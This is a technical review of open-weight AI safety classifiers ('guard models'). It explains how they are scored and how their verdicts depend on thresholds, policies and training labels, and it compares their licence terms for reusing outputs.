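# Open guardrail models and platforms: can openly licensed safety classifiers evaluate each other?

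## What guard models do and how they are scored

A guard model is a classifier that reads what people send to an AI system, or what the system answers, and decides whether the text breaks a safety policy, the written rules for what counts as unsafe. The system is usually a large language model like those behind chatbots. Companies use guards to stop, for example, a request for bomb-making instructions or an answer that encourages self-harm. Since 2023, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several smaller developers have released guards with open weights, which anyone can download and run under stated terms, though the training data may stay closed. Researchers can now easily run several guards on the same text, use one to label data for another, or check one's verdicts with another. It is much less clear when the results are evidence of how good any guard is, because that depends on what a guard does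 with a single request and how researchers count its mistakes.

### Before and after the main model

A chatbot can use guard models to check both prompts and answers. An input guard classifies each prompt before the main model receives it. If the guard flags the prompt, the product can refuse immediately without running the main model. Otherwise, the main model writes an answer, and an output guard classifies that answer before the user sees it.

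*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, describes input guards as a defence against jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training), prompt injection (instructions smuggled into text that the model processes) and attempts to extract personal data. Output guards are meant to catch harmful answers to harmless-looking requests. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. No input guard could have caught this, because the question is harmless. Conversely, if a user asks for help with a crime and the main model refuses, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe. We can therefore infer little about a guard's score on responses from its score on prompts,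 and Artificial Analysis measured only prompts.

Neither input guards nor output guards are secure alone. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, that input guards struggle with attacks such as DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. An output guard can check the resulting answer, but the user has to wait while the model generates it and the guard checks it.

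The main model usually has its own defences, because its developer has trained it to refuse some requests. This training changes the model's weights, whereas a guard can be replaced quickly without changing them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) treats training and separate classifiers as two layers of defence, and Wang and colleagues use a formal definition in which a jailbreak succeeds only if the guard allows it and the main model produces harmful content. If a guard misses a fifth of unsafe prompts, fewer than a fifth of attacks may succeed, because the main model may refuse many of the prompts the guard missed.

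This division of labour also affects what "unsafe" should mean. A chatbot can answer a loaded political question by setting out several views, while a guard mostly has to block or pass. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built a guard for Taiwanese usage and had annotators separate prompts that a product should block outright from those that are merely sensitive and better left to the main model's training. A team that wanted stricter filtering would mark some of those sensitive prompts for blocking, so whether a guard's decision counts as correct could depend on which team's labels are used.

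A guardrail platform is the software that runs one or more guards and acts on their output. The guard returns "unsafe" or a number, and the platform blocks the message, shows a warning or passes the case to a slower model. OpenAI lets whoever deploys its guard choose the action. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, also treat routing and escalation as separate from the choice of model. ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, published their guide.

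### Counting the mistakes

To score a guard model, researchers run it on a test set in which every item has a reference label, the answer counted as correct. Compared with that label, each verdict is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

| | Guard flags the item | Guard passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: unsafe** | True positive (TP): harm caught | False negative (FN): harm missed |
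| **Reference label: safe** | False positive (FP): false alarm | True negative (TN): safe item left alone |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts, with "unsafe" as the positive class, as *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sets them out:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe items that the guard flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are unsafe.
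- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

We also need the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of safe items that the guard wrongly flags. Some sources instead report specificity, which is one minus that rate. F1 can be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which does not include true negatives. F1 therefore does not count the safe messages that a guard correctly leaves alone, which are nearly all the messages in a real product.

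Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, has the opposite fault. On a test where 7% of items are unsafe, a guard that never flags anything is 93% accurate. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that forecast whether an AI agent's next actions will be risky. Because most records were safe, accuracy often stayed fairly high while the models missed a substantial share of the risky cases.

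Many guards produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which content counts as unsafe. *Shieldstral* (2026), a guard from the French company Mistral, uses a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. A guard that flags everything has 100% recall, so a recall figure is nearly worthless without the false positive rate. An F1 score describes a guard at only one threshold. The right threshold depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a clinical tool may accept more false alarms to avoid a miss, while a creative-writing app would tend to accept more misses to avoid false alarms.

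### One guard, two test sets

A guard with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate might classify two sets of 10,000 prompts, each with a different share of unsafe prompts.

| | 7% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 700 | 5,000 |
| Caught (TP) | 560 | 4,000 |
| Missed (FN) | 140 | 1,000 |
| Safe prompts | 9,300 | 5,000 |
| False alarms (FP) | 465 | 250 |
| Precision | about 55% | about 94% |
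| F1 | about 0.65 | about 0.86 |

F1 scores from different test sets cannot be compared directly because they depend on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. Changing only that mix raised the same classifier's F1 by more than 0.2. A guard that flags every prompt scores 0.67 on the half-unsafe set, which is higher than the classifier's 0.65 on the other set.

The general formula, for a share π of unsafe items, recall R and false positive rate F, is

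precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on data where the truth was known. Their detector scanned futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements. In two pools where most candidates were real announcements, its precision averaged 95.5%. In a pool where about one in ten was real, precision fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. However, their counts imply a recall of 90% in one pool and about two thirds in the other two, and the prediction worked because they used each pool's own recall. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix itself, but they do depend on what the items are like, so a guard that catches crude threats may miss disguised ones at any mix.

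*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) assembles 40 test sets, in which the unsafe share runs from 7% in ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts to a public chatbot, to 100% in 19 of the sets. An all-unsafe set has no safe items to flag by mistake, so precision is always perfect and *GuardBench* reports only recall. Llama Guard Defensive, a strict guard, had perfect recall on three such sets. But on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, it had a lower F1 than the original Llama Guard it was built from.

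Even 7% may be too high. Chu and colleagues used automatic scores to select 930 of 21,012 distinct prompts to a Taiwanese assistant for human reading, and found 48 unsafe ones. That is at least 0.23% of all the prompts, since the automatic scores may have missed others. At a rate of 0.23%, our example guard would catch about 18 unsafe prompts in 10,000 and raise about 500 false alarms, for a precision near 3.5%.

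*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models for misconduct, avoids the problem by reporting precision at a stated base rate, so the reader knows the class ratio behind the number. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using F1 to choose among models used as judges, because F1 shifts with the class ratio of the test. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, and for our guard it is 0.875 on both sets.

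Guards scored on the same test set have comparable F1 scores, but similar scores can still hide large differences in how often the guards flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026) tests its own guard and four public ones on the same 72,229 items. Its guard came within about one point of the strongest rival, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on overall F1, but flagged 9.8% of harmless content, under half the rival's rate. A company choosing between the two on F1 alone would miss this difference, which its users would soon notice.

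### From Llama Guard to the models of 2026

Before 2023 the obvious tools for this job were services built to moderate online comments, such as the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. Inan and colleagues at Meta listed their shortcomings as guards: they did not distinguish the user's risks from the assistant's, each enforced a fixed policy, and customers, who had only online access, could not retrain them. In December 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model it had fine-tuned on a fairly small set of prompts and responses labelled by its own staff.

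Others quickly built on it. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard, Google released ShieldGemma, and Meta and outside researchers released new versions of Llama Guard. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned TWGuard from Llama Guard 3. Some open guards are therefore related, which matters if their votes are counted as separate.

In September 2025, Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard, which covers English, Chinese and other languages. OpenAI followed in October with gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a policy the developer writes. Most of the notable releases of 2026 also accept the user's own rules. Mistral announced Shieldstral in August (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B in early October, and Zentropi released another open-weight model, CoPE-B-S1, on October 22 (*Meet CoPE-B-S1*, 2026).

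Writing your own policy is useful, but it complicates scoring because the result then depends on both the guard and the policy text. When Bassani and Sanchez changed only the policy they gave a general-purpose Mistral model, its F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.415 to 0.671.

### What "evaluating each other" can mean

People use the phrase for three quite different practices, and later sections test each of them.

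One guard can label data that developers then use to train or test another. For example, human annotators read 2,939 of the original texts for the TWGuard dataset, but the dataset has 16,832 safe items, drawn from texts that two commercial classifiers had scored as low in toxicity. If both classifiers missed an unsafe prompt, it may well be labeled safe in the dataset, and a guard trained on that data would learn the same mistake. For Shieldstral, Mistral's team had a general language model check the labels in public datasets and removed the items where it disagreed. That removes bad labels, and presumably also some good labels on items that the checking model found hard. According to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral built Shieldstral partly to screen the data it uses to fine-tune other models.

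One guard can also act as a judge and score another's verdicts. OpenAI's internal system is similar. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers select relevant content for a slower reasoning model to review. The reasoning model can overrule false positives, but its reviews cannot measure the classifiers' recall because it receives only the content they select.

Several guards can also be scored on a common test, as in GuardBench and the Artificial Analysis comparison, which ran every model on the same 7,232 prompts. These tests score the guards against reference labels rather than against each other, so the ranking is only as good as the labels. Without labels, the results show only where the guards agree. ROOST and Musubi planned a workshop on this kind of comparison for October 27, 2026, inviting people to bring a policy they work with, run it through several open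 models and look at where the verdicts differ. If the policy settles the case, a disagreement shows that at least one guard has misapplied it, but not which one.

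## How an open guard model reaches a verdict

Two guards can disagree about how to apply a policy only if both are given it, and many guards are never given one. According to OpenAI, developers make the older kind of classifier by labeling thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier has to infer the rules from what the flagged examples have in common. Newer guards take the rules as part of their input, and some have more than two possible verdicts. "Unsafe" may therefore mean different things from different guards.

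The guards discussed here are all built on language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it scores every token in its vocabulary. Developers usually make a guard by fine-tuning such a model to answer with a verdict.

### Categories learned in training

Inan and colleagues build each input to Llama Guard from four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions of what is and isn't acceptable in each, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard's first token is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. For the conversation about buying a tiger, the correct output is "safe" for the user, and "unsafe" with the code O3, criminal planning, for the assistant.

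Llama Guard learned the boundaries of the taxonomy's six categories from part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Only 89 of the labelled prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, compared with 3,915 for criminal planning, so some boundaries are based on far fewer examples than others.

An evaluator can edit the category list because it is part of the input, and Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to handle such edits. In some training examples they deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others they deleted the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them. A taxonomy can therefore be more or less fixed, and researchers disagree about which guards have a fixed one. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists ShieldGemma as unable to take custom categories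 and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, as able to. *Shieldstral* lists the reverse. Both papers treat Llama Guard's taxonomy as fixed, even though the model was trained on edited lists.

WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The paper *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains the refusal verdict with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a guard that detects only harm cannot tell them apart. WildGuard's training data contains 86,759 items covering 13 kinds of harm. Neither *TRACE* nor *Shieldstral* counts WildGuard as adaptable.

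### Rules supplied with the message

To use gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the text to classify in the user message. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model reasons through the policy in a separate channel, then gives its decision in the format the policy specifies, such as a 0 or 1, or a short record naming the violated rule. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

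The guide recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the rules, and borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually". The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 works best. Small differences in wording can change verdicts. Under a sample spam policy in the guide, the model should lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear. If a developer changed that instruction to raise the severity instead, the same weights would presumably produce more flags.

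The written reasoning can help a developer find a badly worded rule, but it isn't a dependable record of how the model applied the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the supplied policy. The developer can also ask for a confidence level, but the model writes a word such as "high" rather than a number that an evaluator can compare with a threshold.

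IBM's Granite Guardian takes a shorter set of rules. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that contains the message, one definition of a risk, and the question of whether the message is harmful under that definition. The model must answer "Yes" or "No". The definition can be one from its training, such as violence or profanity, or one the developer writes. In an IBM example with a custom criterion that a message contains personal information, version 3.3 answers "yes" when the user offers a social security number. That version can write out its reasoning first or answer directly. IBM says custom definitions need testing before use.

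Shieldstral reduces the policy to a single question. Its input has an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no query such as whether the content promotes violence, and the document to judge, which may include an image. A "no" means only that the document does not match the query. For example, one of Mistral's test queries is whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, and one of the texts paired with it describes a kidnapping. The correct answer is "no", although few products would treat the text as safe. An evaluator who read every "no" from Shieldstral as "safe" would count some correct answers as errors.

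### From token scores to a decision

Shieldstral answers in one token, without reasoning first, so its verdict depends on two numbers: z_yes and z_no, the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" at that point. The calculation ignores every other token and turns these two into a probability:

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_yes) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))), so the result depends only on the difference between the two scores. When the scores are equal, the result is 0.5. With a threshold t, the model flags the message when z_yes − z_no is larger than ln(t / (1 − t)).

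Suppose a user writes, "My landlord keeps letting himself in. How do I make him regret it?", and a guard model has to classify whether the message promotes violence. If the model gives "yes" a score of 1.2 and "no" a score of 0.4, the exponentials are about 3.32 and 1.49, so p(yes) = 3.32 / 4.81, or about 0.69. At Mistral's threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the message. A team that wants fewer false alarms might set the threshold at 0.8, and the message would pass. Two evaluators using different thresholds could therefore report opposite verdicts from the same weights on the same message without either making a mistake.

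The 0.69 may not be the actual chance that the message is unsafe. Someone would have to check that against labelled data. The formula also leaves out the probability the model gave to other tokens. If "yes" had 3%, "no" had 1% and everything else had 96%, the formula would still return 0.75. Training on one-word answers should make this rare, but an input in the wrong format could cause it.

Padhi and colleagues compute the score slightly differently. A model's vocabulary may contain both "Yes" and "yes", so they add up the probabilities of all variants of each answer among the 20 most likely tokens, then divide the "yes" total by the sum of both totals. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 30%, "yes" 15% and "No" 40%. Comparing only the capitalised forms gives 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5. Adding the variants gives 0.45 / 0.85, or 0.53, above the threshold. An evaluator who took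 the most likely token would record "No". The verdict in a close case can therefore depend on the code used to read the guard's output.

### A verdict between safe and unsafe

Qwen3Guard's main version also receives a template with a task description, harm categories and the conversation, but its verdict can be "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Along with the verdict, it outputs a harm category and, when judging a response, whether that response is a refusal. The output is ordinary text, so the evaluator's code has to extract the labels. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, does this by pattern matching.

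The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context, or on which applications can reasonably differ. The team using the model decides whether to count such content as safe or unsafe, so the same weights can be stricter or more lenient about borderline content. This choice is coarser than a threshold, which a team can set anywhere between 0 and 1. It also doesn't change the taxonomy, and a team cannot easily replace Qwen3Guard's nine categories.

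A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, uses extra classification layers instead of writing its verdict. These layers give a safety level and a category after every token of an answer, so a platform can stop the main model before it finishes.

### Who labelled the training data

What a guard classifies as "unsafe" depends largely on its training labels. For recent open guards, other models supplied or filtered many of those labels. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about this.

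Qwen gives the fullest account of the process. It trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples, about 27% in Chinese and 22% in English. Some have human labels, but Qwen does not report how many. It used language models to write many of the prompts, often in pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Qwen used models without safety training to write unsafe responses, because its safety-trained models rarely produced any. It then decided the labels by a vote among several Qwen models, with a small set of human-labelled samples as a reference. The combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set.

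"Controversial" items were scarce in this data, so Qwen labeled more of them. It split the data in half and trained two models on one half, varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one model flagged more than the other. It then ran both on the other half, marked the items on which they disagreed as "controversial", and repeated the process with the halves swapped. (Qwen's report contradicts itself about which mix produces the stricter model. It says that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, but also that the "strict" model had extra safe examples.) Finally, Qwen used Qwen3-32B as a teacher to correct the labels, which raised average F1 by about 0.5 to 1.1 points.

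The "controversial" label therefore marks items whose classification changes with Qwen's training mix. People may often disagree about these items, but the procedure doesn't check whether they do. Padhi and colleagues used model uncertainty more informatively. They picked 1,000 items on which an early Granite Guardian was almost evenly split between "Yes" and "No", and paid people to label them.

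OpenAI discloses much less about training. It trained its internal model, Safety Reasoner, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its policy judgments matched correct judgments from human experts. It calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of that approach, fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models. It does not say how many examples it used, which policies they came from, how often the experts disagreed, or whether a model filtered the labels. *TRACE* lists the data only as in-house and gives no size.

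Mistral reports the largest number of samples, about 54.1 million for Shieldstral: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated by a language model, and 4.5 million with images. Each sample pairs a text or image with a question, so one harmful post can produce a "yes" for violence, another "yes" for general harm, and several "no" samples for categories it does not violate. Mistral also duplicated the "yes" samples with new wording. The total therefore can't be compared directly with Qwen's 1.19 million or Llama Guard's 13,997, and *Shieldstral* does not report how many distinct texts there are.

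The public datasets came with labels, and Mistral filtered out those that a language model disputed. For the generated samples, a language model was given a safe text and told to rewrite it so that it violated one category but not a similar one. Mistral then labelled the result "yes" for the first category and "no" for the second. These labels follow the instruction, so they are wrong if the model wrote something milder or broader than it was told to. Adding the generated data to the public data raised Shieldstral's F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a validation set of fine distinctions between categories. However, the same language models had generated that validation set, so some of the gain may come from learning their style. Mistral used different models to generate its final test set.

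*Shieldstral* does not name the source datasets or the models that filtered and rewrote them, so anyone using Shieldstral to check another guard cannot tell from the paper whether both learned from the same labeller. WildGuard's developers disclose that GPT-4 checked the labels on many of their generated items and that OpenAI's moderation service labelled their prompts from real chatbot users. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority vote on 92% of items for prompt harmfulness but only 82% for response harmfulness.

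The guards' training texts also overlap. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard were all trained partly on prompts from Anthropic's public data on harmless behaviour, and *TRACE* lists the same source for ShieldGemma. If these guards agree about a prompt of that kind, it may be partly because they learned from similar ones.

### OpenAI's multi-policy test

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once, which is closer to how a real platform moderates each message. It compared the model's verdict under each policy with a reference label and counted an item as correct only if every verdict matched.

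The table gives the share of items with every label right, before and after OpenAI fine-tuned its general gpt-oss models into guards.

| Size | Original gpt-oss model | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (120b) | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Smaller (20b) | 32.1% | 43.6% |

Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2%, while gpt-5-thinking, a general model from 2025, scored 43.2%. These scores are low partly because errors add up quickly under this rule. If a model judged each policy correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of ten policies right on only 35% of items. OpenAI gives neither the number of policies nor the number of items, so we can't calculate the accuracy per policy. If errors were again independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and about 93% with ten. The test also measures how well a model keeps policies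 separate, since OpenAI found that adding policies to a prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

The most useful comparison is between each guard and the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller one's by 11.5, while moving from the smaller guard to the larger added only 2.7. The smaller guard's lead of 0.4 points over gpt-5-thinking could easily be noise. The test was also internal to OpenAI, and if the company trained the guards on similar policies and labels, some of their advantage comes from that familiarity. On ToxicChat, a public test, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead, with an F1 of 81.0% against 79.9% for the smaller guard and 79.3% for the larger.

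### When the evaluator writes the policy

Evaluators can mostly test a guard with a fixed taxonomy by running it as released. If a guard takes its policy at run time, they must also supply the policy, and the scores depend partly on how well it is written. For the two public tests of its guard, OpenAI supplied adapted versions of its own internal policies. An outside team with less practice at writing policies for that guard might get lower scores with the same weights.

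ShieldGemma shows how large the effect can be. Padhi and colleagues at IBM gave it a single policy, on dangerous content, for every test, and the 9-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.181 on ToxicChat. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists an F1 of 0.694 for the same model on ToxicChat. The two teams may also have used different thresholds and label definitions, so the policy may not explain the whole gap. Even in the IBM test, ShieldGemma scored a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one about 85% of the time. But with that policy and cut-off it flagged too few items, and it caught 26% of the unsafe ones across all of IBM's tests.

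Giving every guard the same text does not make an evaluation fair, because guards take different inputs. A 500-token policy with examples suits gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral expects one question, and WildGuard has no place for either. This affected Mistral's test of how well guards separate similar harms. WildGuard could not be told which harm to look for, so if it flagged the kidnapping text as harmful, that counted as a false alarm. Its F1 for physical harm was 47.0%, against 90.0% for Shieldstral. This shows that WildGuard is the wrong tool for that task, but it is little evidence of how well WildGuard detects harm in general.

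The alternative is to write the best policy for each guard. In the same test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% overall and Mistral's Shieldstral scored 91.3%. Mistral attributes part of the lead to the separate policy prompt that gpt-oss-safeguard received for each category. But gpt-oss-safeguard was also much larger and reasoned before answering, so the result does not show how much each factor contributed.

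Tailored policies also bring a risk of overfitting. OpenAI encourages developers to revise a policy after seeing how the model applies it, which is sensible when building a product. But an evaluator who reads a guard's mistakes on a test set, rewrites the policy and reports the new score on the same items has fitted the policy to the test, even though the model's weights are unchanged. It would be unfair to compare that score with one from a rival guard that ran once with a first-draft policy.

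## How openly licensed guard models are used in research and products

An outside team can rerun a guard with a better policy only if it can get the weights, and it can use the verdicts only in ways the licence permits. Calling a guard "open" doesn't establish whether the weights are available or what the licence allows, because a developer can release or withhold at least four things: the weights, the code that runs them, the training data and the test data.

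Mistral released Shieldstral's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but did not release its training data. NVIDIA (2026) packages one of its guards, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, in a software container. The model is covered by the company's open model licence and the container by its ordinary software licence, so a team that wants to change both has to read two sets of terms.

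OpenGuardrails, a guardrail platform with its own guard model, is more open than most. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes the release of the model, the deployment scripts and 97,000 Chinese samples, all under Apache 2.0. But the samples are translations of five existing datasets that the paper also uses for tests, and the paper does not describe the guard's training data. Rival developers can therefore test the guard on the same items but cannot find out whether it was trained on them. On SafeRLHF, a set of responses, the guard's F1 was 95.4%, while the next best guard reached 70.5%. Either a better guard or training on similar items could explain a gap that large, and outsiders would need the training data to tell which.

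### What the licences allow

Guard model licences differ in whether they cover a model's outputs as well as its weights, so a team that wants to use one guard to label data for another needs to check the first guard's licence.

| Guard | Licence | May its verdicts help train another model? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral | Apache 2.0 | Yes, with no condition on outputs |
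| Original Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2, Llama 3 | No, on Meta's reading |
| Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 | Llama 3.1, Llama 4 | Yes, but the name of a distributed model must begin with "Llama" |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma terms | Yes, but a model trained to perform like Gemma comes under the same terms |
| NVIDIA's NemoGuard 8B | NVIDIA Open Model License and Llama 3.1 | Yes, probably with Llama's naming rule |
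| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | OpenMDW-1.1 and Gemma terms | Yes, probably with Gemma's condition |

Apache 2.0 is the simplest case because it does not mention model outputs. In *For Approval*, a request to approve a new licence on behalf of the Linux Foundation, Dolan (2026) notes that approved open-source licences are "generally silent" about outputs. Apache's conditions apply to people who pass on the weights, who must keep the notices and state what they changed. Qwen3Guard is released under Apache 2.0, so anyone may use it to label prompts and train a competing model on the labels.

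Meta has loosened its terms on training models with Llama outputs. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restrict the use of outputs to train any other AI model. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed it but has set a naming requirement. In Meta's example, a developer who trains a new model on a synthetic dataset created with a Llama model has to release the new model as "Llama Xxxx".

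Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) applies the rule to anyone who uses outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model that they then distribute. Read literally, this includes using outputs to filter training data. If a company deletes every training item that Llama Guard 3 flags and then publishes its chatbot, the chatbot's name should begin with "Llama". The rule doesn't apply if the company keeps the chatbot to itself. Companies whose products had over 700 million monthly users when the licensed model came out need Meta's permission to use it.

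Meta also withholds rights to its multimodal models from companies and individuals based in the EU. Llama Guard 4 accepts images as well as text, so a research group in the EU may have no right to run it. People in the EU who work for a company based elsewhere can still use such models on the job, and customers in the EU can use products that contain them.

Google claims no rights in outputs under its *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed on April 1, 2026, but a model trained on outputs "to perform similarly to Gemma" counts as a derivative. Anyone who distributes a derivative has to pass on the terms and bind recipients to Google's list of prohibited uses. A small guard trained to reproduce ShieldGemma's verdicts would probably count as a derivative, but a chatbot whose training data was only filtered with ShieldGemma probably would not, since it wasn't trained to behave like ShieldGemma. Google's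 terms therefore look looser than Meta's on filtering.

NVIDIA's terms are harder to summarise because the company keeps changing its licence. Under the NVIDIA Open Model License of October 2025, the company claims no ownership of outputs, and an output is not a derivative model. NVIDIA (2026) published an agreement in April with the same terms for outputs. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future models in several families, including Nemotron. That licence expressly places no restrictions on outputs.

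Many of NVIDIA's guards, however, are also subject to the licence of the model they are built on. NVIDIA made Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3, so the Gemma terms apply as well as OpenMDW. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Content Safety* also carries the Llama 3.1 licence. In a forum thread about another NVIDIA model with a similar combination, a user complained that the two licences were incompatible (JLouisBiz, in *Contradictory licensing terms*). The reply, attributed to NVIDIA's lawyers, was that users should comply with both. This may become less of a problem over time, because Google moved the newest Gemma models to Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026).

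The licence terms for a guard model can depend on where a team gets the weights. NVIDIA also offers Meta's Llama Guard 4, and according to NVIDIA's page for the model, its use is governed by the NVIDIA Community Model License as well as Meta's licence. The NVIDIA licence bars people from using outputs to improve any non-NVIDIA model without written approval, which can be given by email. A team that downloaded the same model from Meta would only need to follow the naming rule to use outputs this way.

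Nearly all of these conditions concern training. Using one guard to score another on a test set doesn't create a new model, so neither Meta's naming rule nor Google's derivative clause applies. It is less clear whether the conditions apply when developers use the scores to choose between versions of their guard, because "otherwise improve" could cover that too. Enforcement would also be difficult. For example, *Shieldstral* describes the model that filtered its public data only as an open-source language model, so readers cannot tell which licence covered its outputs.

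### DuoGuard's two licences

DuoGuard is a family of three small guard models with different licences. The 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions build on Qwen 2.5 and carry the Apache 2.0 licence. The 1-billion-parameter version builds on Llama 3.2 and carries Meta's licence, according to *DuoGuard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai.

The guards share an origin in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), which describes training as a game between two models. A generator writes examples in several languages that are hard for the classifier, the classifier trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that, in a theoretical setting, this process converges to an equilibrium. The proof concerns the two models' strategies and does not guarantee that the labels on the generated text match what people would call unsafe.

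All three versions score text on the same 12 categories, so a team could reasonably use any of them to label data. If the team used the Llama-based version and distributed the resulting model, it would have to begin the model's name with "Llama", a restriction that the Qwen-based versions don't have. DuoGuard's developers named their own Llama-based guard DuoGuard-1B-Llama-3.2-transfer, with "Llama" in the middle, although the licence requires it at the beginning. NVIDIA put it first in the full name of NemoGuard.

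The choice of version therefore changes a team's legal duties much more than it is likely to change the labels. A team that labelled data with one version and checked it with another would satisfy both licences, but the check would add little independent evidence because the two versions are likely to give similar labels.

DuoGuard's developers also released its weights and training data at different times. They released the weights in February 2025 but, according to their DuoGuard page, published the seed data and the data from the first training round only about a year later. Anyone who tested the guard in between could not search its training data for test items.

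### What local weights allow an evaluator to do

An evaluator who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the same version. Google reserves the right to update Gemma, but an update does not alter copies already downloaded. When a company hosts a model, it can change the model without changing the model's name.

A model's name does not fully identify its version. Wang and Li fine-tuned OpenGuardrails' guard from a 14-billion-parameter model and compressed it with GPTQ, a method that stores each weight in fewer bits. They describe the result as having 3.3 billion parameters, but GPTQ does not remove parameters. The figure probably reflects memory use, which they report fell by a factor of 4.2, since 14 divided by 4.2 is 3.3. They report that the compressed guard kept over 98% of its accuracy on benchmarks. Some verdicts presumably changed, so a second team that ran the uncompressed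 model would be testing a slightly different guard.

Local weights also give access to raw scores, which the evaluator can combine in new ways. DuoGuard computes a separate probability for each category k from that category's score z_k:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)).

Mozilla.ai's implementation scores a text by the highest of its 12 category probabilities and labels it unsafe if that score exceeds 0.5. A text that gets 0.45 for hate, 0.42 for violent crime and almost nothing elsewhere would therefore pass. If the two probabilities were accurate and independent, the chance that at least one harm was present would be 1 − (0.55 × 0.58), or 68%. Independence is doubtful, since hateful texts are often violent too, but an evaluator needs the raw scores, not just the "safe" label, to compare the two rules on labelled data.

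To repeat a run, an evaluator needs to know its settings. NVIDIA's sample code for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety always picks the most likely token when the model runs directly, but allows a very small amount of randomness when it runs on a server. NVIDIA also lists the software versions it used. An evaluator who records the settings, software versions and exact weights can give another team what it needs to check a surprising verdict.

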